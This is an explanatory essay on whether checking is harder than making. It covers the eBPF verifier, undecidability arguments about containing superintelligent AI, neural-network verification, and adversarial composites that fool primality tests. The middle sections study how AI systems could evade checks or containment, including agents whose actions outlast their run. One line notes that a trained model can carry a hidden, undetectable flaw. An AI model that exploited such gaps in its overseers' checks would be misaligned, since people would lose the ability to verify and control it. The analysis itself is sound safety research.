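The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied to Wentworth that a maker's advantage of this kind may not matter much, because the person who asked for the work can refuse it. He gave the example of asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Making a 12-inch pile is easy, but judging whether a 6.0000001-inch pile is tall enough would take very precise instruments and a careful definition of "tall". The person who asked doesn't have to judge that pile, because they can ask for a taller one.

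He applied the same policy to programs. Suppose he asks for a program that halts and receives one that searches for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers. He can't tell whether it halts, so he asks for another. Rice's theorem shows that no single method can classify every program by its behavior, but someone who wants a halting program will write one that obviously halts.

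Wentworth answered that borderline cases were not the main problem. He thought checking was likely to be harder than making when there is an adversary, perhaps only an implicit one, because the checker must then work for every possible input. Asking for another attempt may not help against an adversary "looking for cases which will fool not only my verifier, but myself".

Here is a small case of that kind, in the C language:

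```
for (unsigned int i = 10; i >= 0; i--)
    printf("%u\n", i);
```

This loop never ends, although it appears to count down from 10 to 0 and stop. An unsigned variable can't hold a negative number, so subtracting 1 from 0 gives the largest value it can hold, usually 4,294,967,295. The condition is therefore always true. A reader who sends back only unclear programs might well accept this one.

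Christiano granted that a programmer could hide a trick like this, but pointed out that Rice's theorem does not cover such tricks. He also expected that, once shown the trick, he would agree that the program's behaviour was no longer obvious. That is true of the countdown, which takes one sentence to explain.

Wentworth doubted that this would always be true. He argued that people would mostly fail to notice any tricks too subtle to confirm even after someone had pointed them out, so the lack of known examples is weak evidence. Christiano replied that we can look for less extreme cases, such as tricks that take an hour or a hundred hours to confirm. He also suggested looking in areas where the truth eventually comes out. For example, if Alice says that some software has a security flaw and nobody can follow her reasoning, she can prove it by breaking in.

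The policy of sending programs back is only as reliable as its test for what counts as clear. A sound checker never accepts a non-halting program, however cleverly an adversary disguises it, but it also rejects some programs that halt. A person judging by impression rejects fewer halting programs but can't guarantee that every accepted program halts. Undecidability therefore doesn't defeat the policy, as Christiano says, though Wentworth is right that "it looks fine to me" is not a sound check.

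#### How Linux rejects what it can't prove

Linux applies the strict version of this policy to eBPF programs, which are small programs that users can load into the kernel, the core of the operating system, for jobs such as filtering network traffic. An endless loop there could freeze the machine. Before Linux runs an eBPF program, a component called the verifier follows its possible paths and tracks what values each variable could have. If the verifier can't establish that the program is safe, Linux doesn't load it.

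Until 2019 the verifier rejected any program with a loop. It now allows ordinary loops if it can follow them to the end, but it rejects a program if it would have to examine more than a million instructions. It can accept a loop that counts to a thousand but will reject one that counts to ten million, even though both obviously stop.

The verifier also has to make sure that a program never reads or writes memory that it shouldn't. No algorithm can decide reachability, which is whether a program can ever get to a given point, for every program. *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard* describes this result as an immediate consequence of the halting theorem. An algorithm that decided reachability could also decide halting by checking whether the program reaches its end. So no verifier can identify every program that avoids a forbidden instruction, and this one rejects some harmless programs.

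Programmers find these rejections annoying but can usually rewrite the program. Suppose a loop reads a message until it finds a zero. The verifier may reject the loop because the message might not contain one. The programmer can make the loop stop after 256 characters, which gives the verifier a limit it can check.

The guarantee depends on the verifier having no bugs. In 2020 Manfred Paul discovered that the verifier miscalculated the possible range of some 32-bit values. At Pwn2Own, a hacking contest, he used this bug to get a harmful program past the verifier and take full control of a Linux machine. Paul was the kind of adversary Wentworth had in mind, but he exploited an ordinary programming error, which the developers could fix.

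Another commenter pointed out that websites often use a similar policy. HTML, the language of web pages, can contain harmful code, and it is hard to verify that a given piece is harmless. Most sites therefore offer visitors a visual editor or a simpler language such as Markdown instead of letting them submit HTML, which makes it much easier to keep harmful code out.

#### Can the maker always rewrite the program?

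A program like S is easy to replace. It does nothing except stop, so the maker can submit a one-line program that stops instead. But some programs that take an input do jobs that no accepted program can do.

Suppose a checker always finishes and accepts only programs that halt on every input. We can number the accepted programs 1, 2, 3 and so on by going through all possible texts in order. Now write a program F that takes a whole number *n* and does the following:

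1. Find accepted program number *n*.
2. Run it on the input *n*.
3. If the output is a number, add 1 to it and output the result. Otherwise, output 0.

F halts on every input, because the checker always finishes and every accepted program halts. We can assume that the checker accepts infinitely many programs, so step 1 always succeeds. But F's output differs from program 1's on the input 1, from program 2's on the input 2, and so on. No accepted program matches F on every input, so the checker will reject F however the maker rewrites it.

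Sending programs back can therefore rule out some jobs altogether, as well as some ways of doing them. But F is an artificial job built from the checker itself, and a network filter doesn't need to do anything like it.

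## Does undecidability show that AI systems cannot be checked?

Several papers apply the halting problem to AI safety. An AI system is a program, and no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will ever do something harmful. The best-known of these papers, *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021), concludes that it is impossible to totally contain a superintelligence, a hypothetical system far more intelligent than any person.

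### Harm that depends on halting

Alfonseca and colleagues imagine a guard made of two algorithms. Harm takes a program R and an input D, and determines whether running R on D would harm people. Control runs R if it wouldn't and blocks it otherwise. To show that Harm can't exist, they write a program called HaltHarm, which takes any program T and any input I:

```
run T on I
harm humans
```

The argument then goes as follows:

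1. T runs in isolation, so it can't hurt anyone itself.
2. HaltHarm reaches its second line only if T halts on I, so it does harm exactly when T halts on I.
3. If Harm were right about every program and input, we could apply it to HaltHarm and find out whether any T halts on any I.
4. No algorithm can do that, so Harm can't exist.
5. A superintelligent system could run any program on any input, and would have at least one way to harm people.
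6. Containing it would require the answers that Harm was supposed to give, so no algorithm can contain it.

The proof that Harm can't exist is correct. It is the argument behind Rice's theorem, with harming people in place of squaring numbers.

The conclusion about containment depends on a strict definition. Alfonseca and colleagues call a system containable only if the guard blocks it when there is reason to predict harm and lets it run otherwise. A guard that also blocks some harmless programs fails this definition but could still keep everyone safe. Linux takes this approach when it rejects eBPF programs that it can't prove safe. Alfonseca and colleagues infer that the best we can hope for is a small but positive error rate, but a sound checker's only errors would be rejections of harmless systems.

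They also suggest that judging a superintelligent machine must be harder than judging Busy Beaver machines, which have only a few states. But the Busy Beaver problem concerns every machine of a given size, while a safety check concerns one machine. A large program can also be easier to judge than a small one. A million-line program with no loops or recursive calls obviously halts, but nobody knows whether Antihydra, a six-state machine, does.

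### Particular programs and arbitrary ones

The following month, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), which is based on the difference between particular programs and arbitrary ones. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Likewise, engineers need to predict only the programs they intend to run, and can write them to be easier to analyse. Formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets its specification, has even worked for an operating system.

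This reply needs refining, because HaltHarm is a single program with two fixed lines, yet no algorithm can determine for every T and I whether it will do harm. Examining one program at a time therefore doesn't avoid undecidability if that program runs any program it is given. But nobody needs such an algorithm to reject HaltHarm, since it will do harm if someone gives it a T that halts.

Alfonseca and colleagues address the suggestion that we stick to programs we can analyse. They argue that verification works only for highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. A superintelligent system would be written in a general-purpose language, have powerful sensors and take the state of the world as its input. They think machines would need these features to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change.

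CSER answers that designers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs, even one that surpasses people at every task they routinely face. It would run programs likely to finish and help with the problem at hand. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program, but we don't conclude that people are unpredictable in principle.

Termination provers handle many programs written in C, a general-purpose language, so using such a language is not a decisive obstacle to checking. Modern AI systems are a bigger problem for the reply. Engineers write the training code, but training sets the billions of numbers that determine what the system does, and nobody chooses those numbers to be easy to analyse. CSER concedes that complex programs may be unpredictable in practice and calls their unintended consequences a great potential source of risk.

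### Building the guarantee in

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) draw a different conclusion from the same theorem in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They argue that because no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned, designers should build alignment into the architecture. They had made this argument in a 2024 preprint, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*.

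Their definition of alignment relies on a judge, a program that reads a model's input and output and approves or rejects the output. A model is aligned if the judge would approve its output for every input. To guarantee this, designers could start with components that are provably aligned and combine them only in ways that preserve alignment. Or they could add the judge as a filter, so that the system returns a fixed, approved output whenever the judge rejects the model's own. The filter works for any model that halts, although a system that keeps returning the fixed output may not be very useful.

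Melo and colleagues also want the whole system to halt, and propose two methods. One is a counter that stops the system after a fixed number of steps. The other is to give the system a score of *R*(*s*) − *C*(*t*), where *R*(*s*) is the reward for reaching state *s* and *C*(*t*) is a penalty that grows with time until it exceeds any possible reward. The counter works whatever the system is computing. The penalty makes stopping the better choice, but this helps only if the system acts to maximize its score, which is the kind of property they wanted to guarantee.

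They say that guaranteed halting makes alignment decidable, though checking it may take too much computation to be practical. But decidability also requires a limit on the size of the input. Suppose a program takes a number *n*, runs some machine T for *n* steps, and gives a forbidden output if T has stopped by then. This program always halts, but it avoids the forbidden output for every *n* only if T runs for ever, and no algorithm can decide that for every T. A fixed limit on the total number of steps also limits the input, because a program can read only so much in that time.

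### Systems that change over time

In the June 2026 preprint on the unverifiability of AGI (artificial general intelligence) alignment, Gumbau Mezquita objects that this restriction helps only with one fixed, finite system. A general AI that modifies itself might turn into many other systems, so he argues that a guarantee would have to cover every possible finite configuration. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary logical statement holds in all finite structures.

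But a computer with *M* bits of memory has at most 2^*M* states, which include every program it could write into that memory. A system that modifies itself on fixed hardware is therefore still one finite system. The objection is stronger if the system can keep adding hardware.

#### Passing every test while failing elsewhere

His theorem on bounded checking concerns a checker that tests a changing system at every stage. The theorem makes these assumptions:

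- There are infinitely many possible inputs, and the checker sees the system's behaviour on only finitely many of them at each stage.
- An algorithm can work out in advance which inputs the checker will test.
- The checker has limited time, and its verdict depends only on the behaviour it sees.
- The checker accepts the system whenever all of that behaviour is correct.

For any such checker, there is a sequence of unsafe programs, each computed from the one before, all of which the checker accepts.

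Suppose a checker receives a new program each day that is meant to square whole numbers, and on day *t* tests it on every number from 0 to *t*. The day-100 program correctly squares every number up to 100 and outputs −1 for anything larger. The day-101 program does the same with 101 as its limit, and so on. Each program passes all its tests but gives wrong answers for infinitely many numbers.

This result holds even if every program halts, and it doesn't depend on Rice's theorem, because a finite number of tests can't determine what a program does on infinitely many inputs. It doesn't require changes over time either, since for any one set of tests, a single program can pass them all and still fail on other inputs.

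The theorem doesn't cover checkers that read the program. A ranking function, for example, can show that a loop ends for every starting value without testing any of them. When a sound checker lacks a proof, it often has to reject a system even after seeing only correct behaviour. Gumbau Mezquita says that a checker that may do this offers no basis for trust, because it turns away safe systems, but that objection would count against sound checkers too.

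#### Predicting the next version

A second theorem in the preprint concerns the rule by which a system modifies itself. For certain rules, no algorithm can decide for every program whether a modification would leave its status, safe or unsafe, unchanged. The theorem requires the following:

- What the new program computes depends only on what the old program computes.
- A program that never outputs anything counts as unsafe, and the rule turns it into another unsafe program.
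- The rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one.

Gumbau Mezquita himself describes this as Rice's theorem applied one level up, to the property of keeping the same status.

He concludes that even if we know a program is safe, no algorithm can decide whether its next version will be. This doesn't follow for every rule for producing new versions, and his own example is an exception. In it, "safe" means giving an output for every input, and the rule always produces a program that gives no output for any input except possibly 0. Every new version is therefore unsafe, and we can predict this without any calculation.

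For other rules, the conclusion is right. Suppose "safe" means outputting 0 on input 0, and the new program runs the old one on input 1 before outputting 0. The new program is safe only if the old one halts on input 1, which we can't infer from the old program being safe.

Designers could avoid the problem by allowing only a fixed set of modifications that keep a safe program safe. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the theorem may not apply to a restricted rule, but says the system would lose some of its capacity to improve itself. Designers could also make the system stop after each change and wait for a new check. That prevents an unchecked version from acting, but doesn't guarantee that the check will succeed.

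### A fixed neural network always halts

A neural network passes numbers through layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed weights, adds the products and a constant, and applies a simple function to the result. An ordinary network does a fixed amount of work for each input, so it always halts.

If the input has *L* bits, we could run the network on all 2^*L* possible inputs and settle any decidable question about its outputs, as Melo and colleagues note. This avoids undecidability but can take an enormous amount of time. A network with five 32-bit inputs has about 10⁴⁸ possible inputs, and checking a billion a second would take about 5 × 10³¹ years.

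Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. This lets us check many inputs at once. For example, we might want to know whether a network that outputs ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*), with one input *x* between −1 and 1, can ever output more than 1.5. Neither unit can output more than 1, so the total is at most 2, which doesn't settle the question. We can then split the problem into two cases. The output is *x* if *x* is positive or 0, and −*x* if *x* is negative. In both cases it is at most 1, so it never exceeds 1.5.

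Leading verification tools work in a similar way, calculating bounds and splitting into cases when the bounds are too loose. Each ReLU can double the number of cases, so a network with *n* ReLUs may need up to 2^*n* cases.

Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, prove that the general problem is NP-complete. In this problem, linear inequalities specify which inputs are allowed and which outputs we are looking for, and the question is whether any allowed input produces such an output. Their proof has two parts:

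- **The problem is in NP.** A witness specifies, for each ReLU, whether its sum is positive. The rest of the problem then contains only linear equations and inequalities, which an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. An earlier proof by Katz and colleagues used the input itself as the witness, without showing that a suitable input could always be written briefly.
- **The problem is NP-hard.** If *a*, *b* and *c* are each 0 or 1, then 1 − ReLU(1 − *a* − *b* − *c*) is 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. Units like this can represent the conditions in a 3-SAT formula, and adding their outputs counts how many conditions are met. Further units make sure that the inputs can only be 0 or 1.

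The problem remains NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and a single output. Checking a network for harmful outputs is therefore like checking the device with switches, because a flaw always has a short witness but the absence of flaws may not have one.

#### How large a network can exact methods handle?

There is no single size limit, because the difficulty also depends on the question and on how many inputs can vary. NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and a large network can be easy to check for a narrow property. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, list the problems set for the leading tools, including these:

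| Type of network | Parameters (weights and constants) | Inputs | Question |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | 6 | Is the controller stable in a given region? |
| Image classifier (transformer) | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Can a tiny change to every pixel change the label? |
| Estimator of an aircraft part's remaining life | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | Does the estimate stay within an expected range? |
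| Generator of road images | 500,000–68 million | 5 | Does the car appear at about the requested distance? |
| Image classifier (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | About 150,000 | Can changes to between one pixel and all of them change the label? |

The table lists the sizes of the networks in the competition, and the tools didn't necessarily solve every problem. The transformers, the type of network behind most language models, had only two or three layers because the benchmark's organisers had shrunk them to make verification more manageable. Kaulen and colleagues still describe neural network verification as an open problem. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, over a thousand times as many as the largest network in the table.

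### Agents with tools and growing memory

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The software around the model adds each token to the text and runs the network again, until the network produces an end marker. The network might never produce one, so the software also stops after a fixed number of tokens. Each reply is therefore a finite computation, but we can't try every prompt. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens.

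An agent runs the model inside another loop, in which it can use tools, read the results and save notes. If the memory can grow without limit, such a system can run any program. The blog post *The hard problem of hard alignment* describes a language model that simulates a Turing machine, writing a harmless sentence for each step and a sentence advocating violence if the machine halts. This works like HaltHarm, so no algorithm can decide for every machine whether the violent sentence will appear, although we could still decide what the network does in any single step.

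CSER's suggestion that an AI needn't run arbitrary programs is harder to apply when people want agents to write and run code. Designers can restore decidability by limiting the agent's memory or the number of steps it takes, but checking may still take far too much computation. A million bits of memory allows 2^1,000,000 states. Melo and colleagues suggest aiming for something more like 2^80, though even that many steps would take 38 million years at a billion a second.

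A limit on steps also covers only the agent's own computation. If the agent sends an email or starts a program on another computer, the effects may continue after the agent stops, and predicting them requires a model of the outside world. Sasaki and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction for networks that control physical systems. VNN-COMP checks the network's outputs on their own, while a separate competition checks how the network and the system it controls behave together.

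Nor does a filter on each output solve the problem, because a series of individually acceptable actions can add up to a harmful plan.

### What should the checker look for?

We may be unable to check an AI system because no general algorithm exists, because the computation is too large, or because people don't agree on what the system should do. These obstacles don't always occur together.

| Question | Is there a general algorithm? | Is the computation feasible? | Is there an agreed specification? |
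|---|---|---|---|
| Will an arbitrary program ever harm people? | No | – | No |
| Does a network for managing a power grid keep generators within their limits? | Yes | Depends on the network | Yes |
| Can a language model give a harmful reply to any prompt of up to 1,000 tokens? | Yes, once "harmful" has a computable definition | Not by trying every prompt | No |
| Will an agent with unlimited memory ever harm people? | No | – | No |

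The undecidability proofs assume that somebody has already written the specification. Alfonseca and colleagues suppose that we could write a perfectly reliable set of control strategies in a programming language. Melo and colleagues take the judge as given and acknowledge that defining it would be the main difficulty in practice. Even with unlimited computing power, a computer that tried every prompt would need a way to tell which replies were harmful.

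Formal verification works best when engineers can state exactly what they want, as they can for a generator's maximum output. It is harder to specify what an image classifier should do, because nobody has a formula for whether a picture contains a cat, which is why people train networks to recognise cats. The competition's image problems instead involve checking whether small changes to particular pictures can change the label. A network could keep its labels constant without being able to recognise cats, for example by labelling every picture "cat".

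## What changes when an adversary chooses the input?

"Semiprime" has an exact definition, so anyone testing for one knows what to look for. How hard the testing is depends on where the numbers come from.

Suppose the input is a large random number. The chance that no prime up to *x* divides it is the product of the terms (1 − 1/*p*) for all primes *p* up to *x*, which is the product called *C* in Kalai's method. By Mertens' theorem (1874), this product is close to 0.5615/ln *x* when *x* is large. For *x* = 1,000,000, ln *x* is about 13.8 and the chance is about 4 per cent. So about 96 per cent of large random numbers have a prime factor below a million, which trial division finds almost at once. Dividing by that factor and testing the quotient for primality then shows whether the number is a semiprime.

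Better methods find a factor in even more cases. The elliptic-curve method, whose running time depends mainly on the size of the factor it finds, can usually find one of 30 digits or fewer within hours, and about 99.2 per cent of large random numbers have a factor that small.

A recogniser can also score well on random numbers by guessing. Only about one in 190 random 2,048-bit numbers is a semiprime, so a program that always prints "no" is right 99.5 per cent of the time. One that looks for factors below a million, and prints "no" if it finds none, is right 99.7 per cent of the time.

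Hard cases are a small minority of random numbers, but anyone can make one by multiplying two random 1,024-bit primes. Neither program will ever recognise the product as a semiprime.

### Functions that are hard to undo

Multiplying two large primes is a candidate for what cryptographers call a one-way function. A function *f* is one-way if it meets two conditions:

- A polynomial-time algorithm can compute *f*(*x*) from *x*.
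- If someone picks *x* at random and reveals only *f*(*x*), every polynomial-time algorithm has a negligible chance of finding an input that gives the same output.

"Negligible" means that as the length *n* of the input grows, the chance eventually falls below 1/*n*^*c* for every fixed power *c*. The algorithm succeeds if it finds any input with the same output, even if it isn't the original *x*. When the input is two primes, this makes little difference, because no other pair of primes has the same product.

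The second condition is about random inputs, so it is a form of average-case hardness. The maker picks the primes at random, but their products are not distributed like random numbers.

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would also show that P and NP differ, because if they were equal, an algorithm could quickly find an input for any given output. Levin described a particular function that is one-way if any function is.

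### Can Grouse stump Gauss?

In a well-known story, a teacher told his class to add the numbers from 1 to 100, and the young Gauss found the answer almost immediately. *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (Impagliazzo, 1995) adds a sequel in which the teacher, Professor Grouse, wants revenge and looks for problems that Gauss can't solve. Grouse also has to show the class the answer afterwards, so he needs problems whose answers are quick to check, which puts them in NP.

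Whether Grouse can succeed depends on facts about computation that nobody has established. Impagliazzo describes five possible worlds:

| World | What is true there | What Grouse can do |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P equals NP, or something close to it | Nothing, since Gauss can solve any problem whose answer is quick to check |
| Heuristica | Some NP problems are hard in the worst case, but all are easy on average | Find a hard problem, but only by spending a long time looking |
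| Pessiland | Some NP problems are hard on average, but there are no one-way functions | Set problems that neither he nor Gauss can solve |
| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key cryptography is impossible | Set problems that he can answer and Gauss can't |
| Cryptomania | Public-key cryptography is possible | Agree on such a problem with another pupil while Gauss listens |

"Easy on average" here covers every samplable distribution, meaning one from which a polynomial-time program can draw random instances.

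In Heuristica, Grouse might need a week to find a problem that takes Gauss more than a day to solve. Impagliazzo points out that Heuristica could still be worse than Algorithmica, because these delays can compound. Suppose solving a problem takes twice as long as thinking it up, and each solution leads to the next problem. If the first problem takes an hour to think up and two hours to solve, the second takes three hours to reach and six to solve. The solving time triples with each problem, so the eleventh would take more than 13 years.

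Hard cases can also turn up in Heuristica without anyone intending harm. Impagliazzo's example is designing the smallest circuit that computes a given function. The designer needs a way to check whether a circuit computes the function correctly. Heuristica has a checker that works for most circuits, but the smallest correct ones are unusual and could be exactly the ones it gets wrong. Searching for the best candidate can therefore lead to inputs that the checker gets wrong, just as an adversary would.

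#### Why Grouse can't know the answers in Pessiland

Impagliazzo calls Pessiland the worst of all possible worlds. Hard problems are plentiful there, but nobody can make one together with its answer:

1. Suppose Grouse has a program that makes random choices and outputs a problem with its answer.
2. Consider the function that takes those random choices and gives only the problem.
3. Pessiland has no one-way functions, so Gauss can almost always find some choices that lead to the same problem.
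4. He runs Grouse's program with those choices and reads off an answer.

In Minicrypt, by contrast, Grouse can pick a random *x*, compute *y* = *f*(*x*) with a one-way function *f*, and ask Gauss for an input that gives *y*. Grouse already knows one such input, *x*. Hard problems with known answers exist exactly when one-way functions do.

The same reasoning applies to recognising. Suppose a maker tosses a coin, then multiplies two random primes if it lands heads or three if it lands tails. In Pessiland, a recogniser given the product can almost always find choices that lead to it, including the coin toss. No number is both a product of two primes and a product of three, so the toss found must match the maker's. Random products of two primes would therefore be easy to recognise, even though P and NP differ in Pessiland.

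It is therefore not enough for P to differ from NP for semiprimes to be easy to make and hard to recognise. One-way functions must also exist, and even their existence is no guarantee, because factoring could be easy while some other function is one-way.

*Is it Easier to Prove Theorems that are Guaranteed to be True?* (2019) proves that if some NP problem is hard on average at every sufficiently large input length, then either one-way functions exist or there is a search problem that is hard on average even though every instance has an answer. Pessiland has no one-way functions, so if it has such an NP problem, Grouse could still set hard questions that are certain to have answers, though he couldn't find the answers himself. These questions can't replace semiprimes, because a recogniser that has to decide whether an answer exists can always output yes.

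Nobody knows how to rule out Heuristica or Pessiland. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) discusses one open question about them, which is whether every NP problem would be easy on average if we could always quickly estimate the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string within a time limit. *Quantum Pessiland* (2026) adds that quantum cryptography might be possible without one-way functions, and asks whether there could be a world where NP is hard on average but even quantum cryptography fails.

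In 1995, Impagliazzo thought Cryptomania was the closest to the real world because, as far as anyone knew, RSA was secure. He warned against taking this for granted, since nobody had proved that factoring is hard.

### Using an algorithm against itself

Now suppose that Grouse has a complete description of Gauss's method. In *If NP Languages are Hard on the Worst-Case*, Gutfreund, Shaltiel and Ta-Shma (2007) prove that if P and NP differ, someone with a description of any polynomial-time algorithm that tries to decide satisfiability (SAT) can efficiently produce formulas that the algorithm gets wrong.

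Call the algorithm B. The first step is to turn B into a finder, which builds a setting that makes the formula true by asking B yes/no questions, as in the Sudoku example. Take the formula from an earlier section:

(*A* or *B*) and (not *B* or *C*)

If B answers yes, the finder gives B two shorter formulas, one with *A* set to true and one with *A* set to false. If B answers yes to either, the finder keeps that value and moves on to the next variable. If B answers no to both, at least one of its three answers must be wrong, though we may not know which, because the original formula is satisfiable exactly when at least one of the shorter ones is.

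If B's answers never contradict each other, the finder gets a complete setting, which it can check. So whenever the finder fails on a satisfiable formula, either B wrongly answered no at the start or the finder has found a contradiction in B's answers.

The second step uses B to look for its own mistakes:

1. Choose a length *n* and consider this claim: "There is a satisfiable formula of length *n* for which the finder finds no solution."
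2. The claim has a short witness, consisting of the formula and a setting that makes it true. A checker can test the setting and run the finder. The claim is therefore in NP, and we can translate it into a SAT formula, F.
3. Run the finder on F. If B answers no and the claim is true, B is wrong about F.
4. If B contradicts itself, we have three formulas, and B is wrong about at least one of them.
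5. Otherwise, the finder finds a witness, which contains a satisfiable formula that the finder can't solve. Run the finder on that formula. Either B answers no, which is wrong, or it contradicts itself and again gives us three formulas.

We therefore get at most three formulas, and B is wrong about at least one of them. Choosing among them at random gives a samplable distribution on which B often fails. Gutfreund and colleagues prove a similar result for algorithms that make random choices.

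The theorem has several conditions:

- **P and NP must differ.** Otherwise, B might be correct on every formula.
- **It works for infinitely many lengths, but not necessarily all.** If the claim in step 1 is false for some *n*, the procedure may produce nothing useful.
- **The formulas are aimed at B.** Another algorithm may handle them easily.
- **Making them can take longer than B takes.** The procedure is efficient in the sense of polynomial time, but it has to run B many times.

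The last two conditions make the method unsuitable for cryptography. An attacker can choose a different algorithm after seeing the formula, and is usually willing to spend far more time than the person who made it. Gutfreund and colleagues also construct a single distribution that is hard for every polynomial-time algorithm, unless NP is easy in the worst case, but sampling from it takes slightly more than polynomial time.

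The theorem does rule out a sixth world, called Super-Heuristica, where some NP problems would be hard in the worst case but each would have a single algorithm that does well on every samplable distribution. In Heuristica, each distribution may need its own algorithm, so whoever moves second has the advantage. Gauss can prepare if he knows how Grouse will pick the problems, and Grouse can find hard ones if he knows what algorithm Gauss will use.

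This is much like the self-checking program for halting, which runs a checker on its own text and stops if the checker rejects it. Both constructions start from the code of the algorithm they are meant to defeat, and both can be repeated against any repaired version. A formula can state that the algorithm makes a mistake, though unlike a program it can't run the algorithm and do the opposite.

The halting construction is stronger, because it needs no unproved assumption and produces one specific program whose behaviour we know if the checker is sound. But neither construction produces an input that is hard for everyone, whereas multiplying two large random primes seems to.

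### Composites that pass for primes

A primality test can be reliable for random numbers but unreliable for numbers that an adversary picked. With random bases, an odd composite passes *t* rounds of the Miller-Rabin test with probability at most (1/4)^*t*, whoever chose it. But this bound holds only if the bases are independent of the number, so that an adversary can't predict them.

The composite number 91 fails the test with base 2, as an earlier section showed, but it passes with base 10. Dividing 10³ by 91 leaves remainder 90, and so does dividing 10⁴⁵, which is (10³)¹⁵. That last remainder is enough for 91 to pass. It passes with 18 of the 90 bases from 1 to 90. An adversary who knew that a test would use only base 10 could submit 91 and have it accepted as prime.

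Albrecht, Massimo and colleagues (2018), in *Prime and Prejudice*, tried this kind of attack on widely used cryptographic libraries. They read each library's code to learn how it chose bases, then constructed composites to exploit that choice. Here are some of the results, where *t* is the number of rounds:

| Library | How it chose bases | Documented chance of accepting a composite | Highest rate achieved |
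|---|---|---:|---:|
| OpenSSL | At random, two rounds for long numbers | Below 1 in 10²⁴ | 1 in 16 |
| GNU GMP | From a generator that always started in the same state | (1/4)^*t* | 100% for up to 15 rounds |
| Mini-GMP | From a fixed formula | (1/4)^*t* | 100% for up to 101 rounds |
| JSBN | At random from the primes below 1,000 | Below (1/2)^*t* | 100% |
| LibTomMath | In order from a fixed list of primes | (1/4)^*t* | 100% |
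| Java | At random, plus a different kind of test | Below (1/2)^*t* | 0% for numbers of at least 100 bits |

OpenSSL chose unpredictable bases but used too few. Most composites fail the test with nearly every base, so two rounds are enough for a random 2,048-bit number. An adversary can instead submit a product (2*x* + 1)(4*x* + 1), where *x* is odd and both factors are prime. (The number 91 has this form, with *x* = 3.) For large numbers of this kind, nearly a quarter of all bases fail to expose the composite, so it passes two rounds about once in 16 attempts.

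GMP's primality test used bases that looked random but depended only on the number being tested, so anyone could work them out in advance. With fresh random bases, a composite would pass 15 rounds, the minimum that GMP's documentation recommended, less than once in a billion attempts. Albrecht and colleagues used 33,885 processor-core hours to find a 1,024-bit composite that passes all 15 rounds every time with GMP's bases.

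JSBN did choose its bases at random, but from only 168 primes. The researchers constructed a 4,279-bit composite that passes the test with all of them, so extra rounds don't help.

#### Why a false prime is useful

Many programs test whether numbers supplied by someone else are prime. In Diffie-Hellman key exchange, two people agree on a secret over a public channel using a public prime *p*, often with a second prime *q* that divides *p* − 1. If *q* is secretly a product of smaller primes, an eavesdropper can break the exchange by solving a separate, easier problem for each smaller prime. For example, the messaging service Telegram's server supplies these numbers, so a user's program has to check them.

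Botan, another library, had a weaker setting that tested *q* with only six random bases. Albrecht and colleagues constructed a 160-bit *q* that passes this test about once in 4,096 attempts and reduces the work of breaking the exchange to about 2²⁸ steps. The low pass rate gives less protection if a program silently rejects bad numbers and requests more, because the adversary can keep sending them until one passes. Christiano's policy of sending unclear work back has the same weakness when the checker makes random errors and a rejection carries no penalty for the adversary.

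OpenSSL's key exchange escaped the attack because it also requires (*p* − 1)/2 to be prime, and the team had no way to construct harmful numbers that meet this condition.

Under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a model can also hide a flaw in it that no efficient test will find.

#### What the libraries changed

Albrecht and colleagues recommended that libraries assume the worst case unless the user says the number is random. To achieve its documented error rate, OpenSSL would then need 40 rounds for long numbers instead of two.

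Their preferred remedy was the Baillie-PSW test, which combines one round of Miller-Rabin, always using base 2, with a test based on Lucas sequences. It takes about as long as three rounds of Miller-Rabin. The adversary knows exactly what the test will do, but no composite below 2⁶⁴ passes both parts, and nobody has found a larger one that does. That doesn't prove that none exist, and Carl Pomerance has given a heuristic argument that infinitely many do, so the test is secure only as long as nobody can find one.

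The libraries' responses varied. When the paper appeared:

- WolfSSL had switched to pseudorandom bases and increased the number of rounds for Diffie-Hellman.
- Botan had increased its rounds and added the Lucas test.
- LibTomMath and LibTomCrypt were moving to Baillie-PSW.
- Bouncy Castle was replacing its check of Diffie-Hellman numbers with a list of approved ones.
- OpenSSL was revising its code for other reasons, but its default settings remained weak against adversaries.
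- GMP, Mini-GMP and Cryptlib had made no changes, and JSBN's developer had not replied.

Programmers could easily get the number of rounds wrong. Massimo and Paterson, in *A Performant, Misuse-Resistant API for Primality Testing*, later designed a test that requires programmers to supply only the number to be tested. Its guarantee covers every input, including those an adversary has chosen.

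## Can the maker be asked for evidence that is easy to check?

Anyone who must rely on a number from a possible adversary can refuse it unless it comes with evidence. For a semiprime, its two prime factors are enough. Checking them takes well under a second even for a 2,048-bit semiprime, though the checker must choose the bases for the primality tests at random after receiving the factors.

A maker who is asked for the factors may have good reason to refuse. In *Zero Knowledge Interactive Proofs of Knowledge*, Tompa imagines an associate who hands over a 500-digit number and claims to know its factors, but insists on keeping them secret. Owners of RSA keys need to keep their factors secret because anyone who has them can work out the private key.

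### Proving the form of a number without revealing its factors

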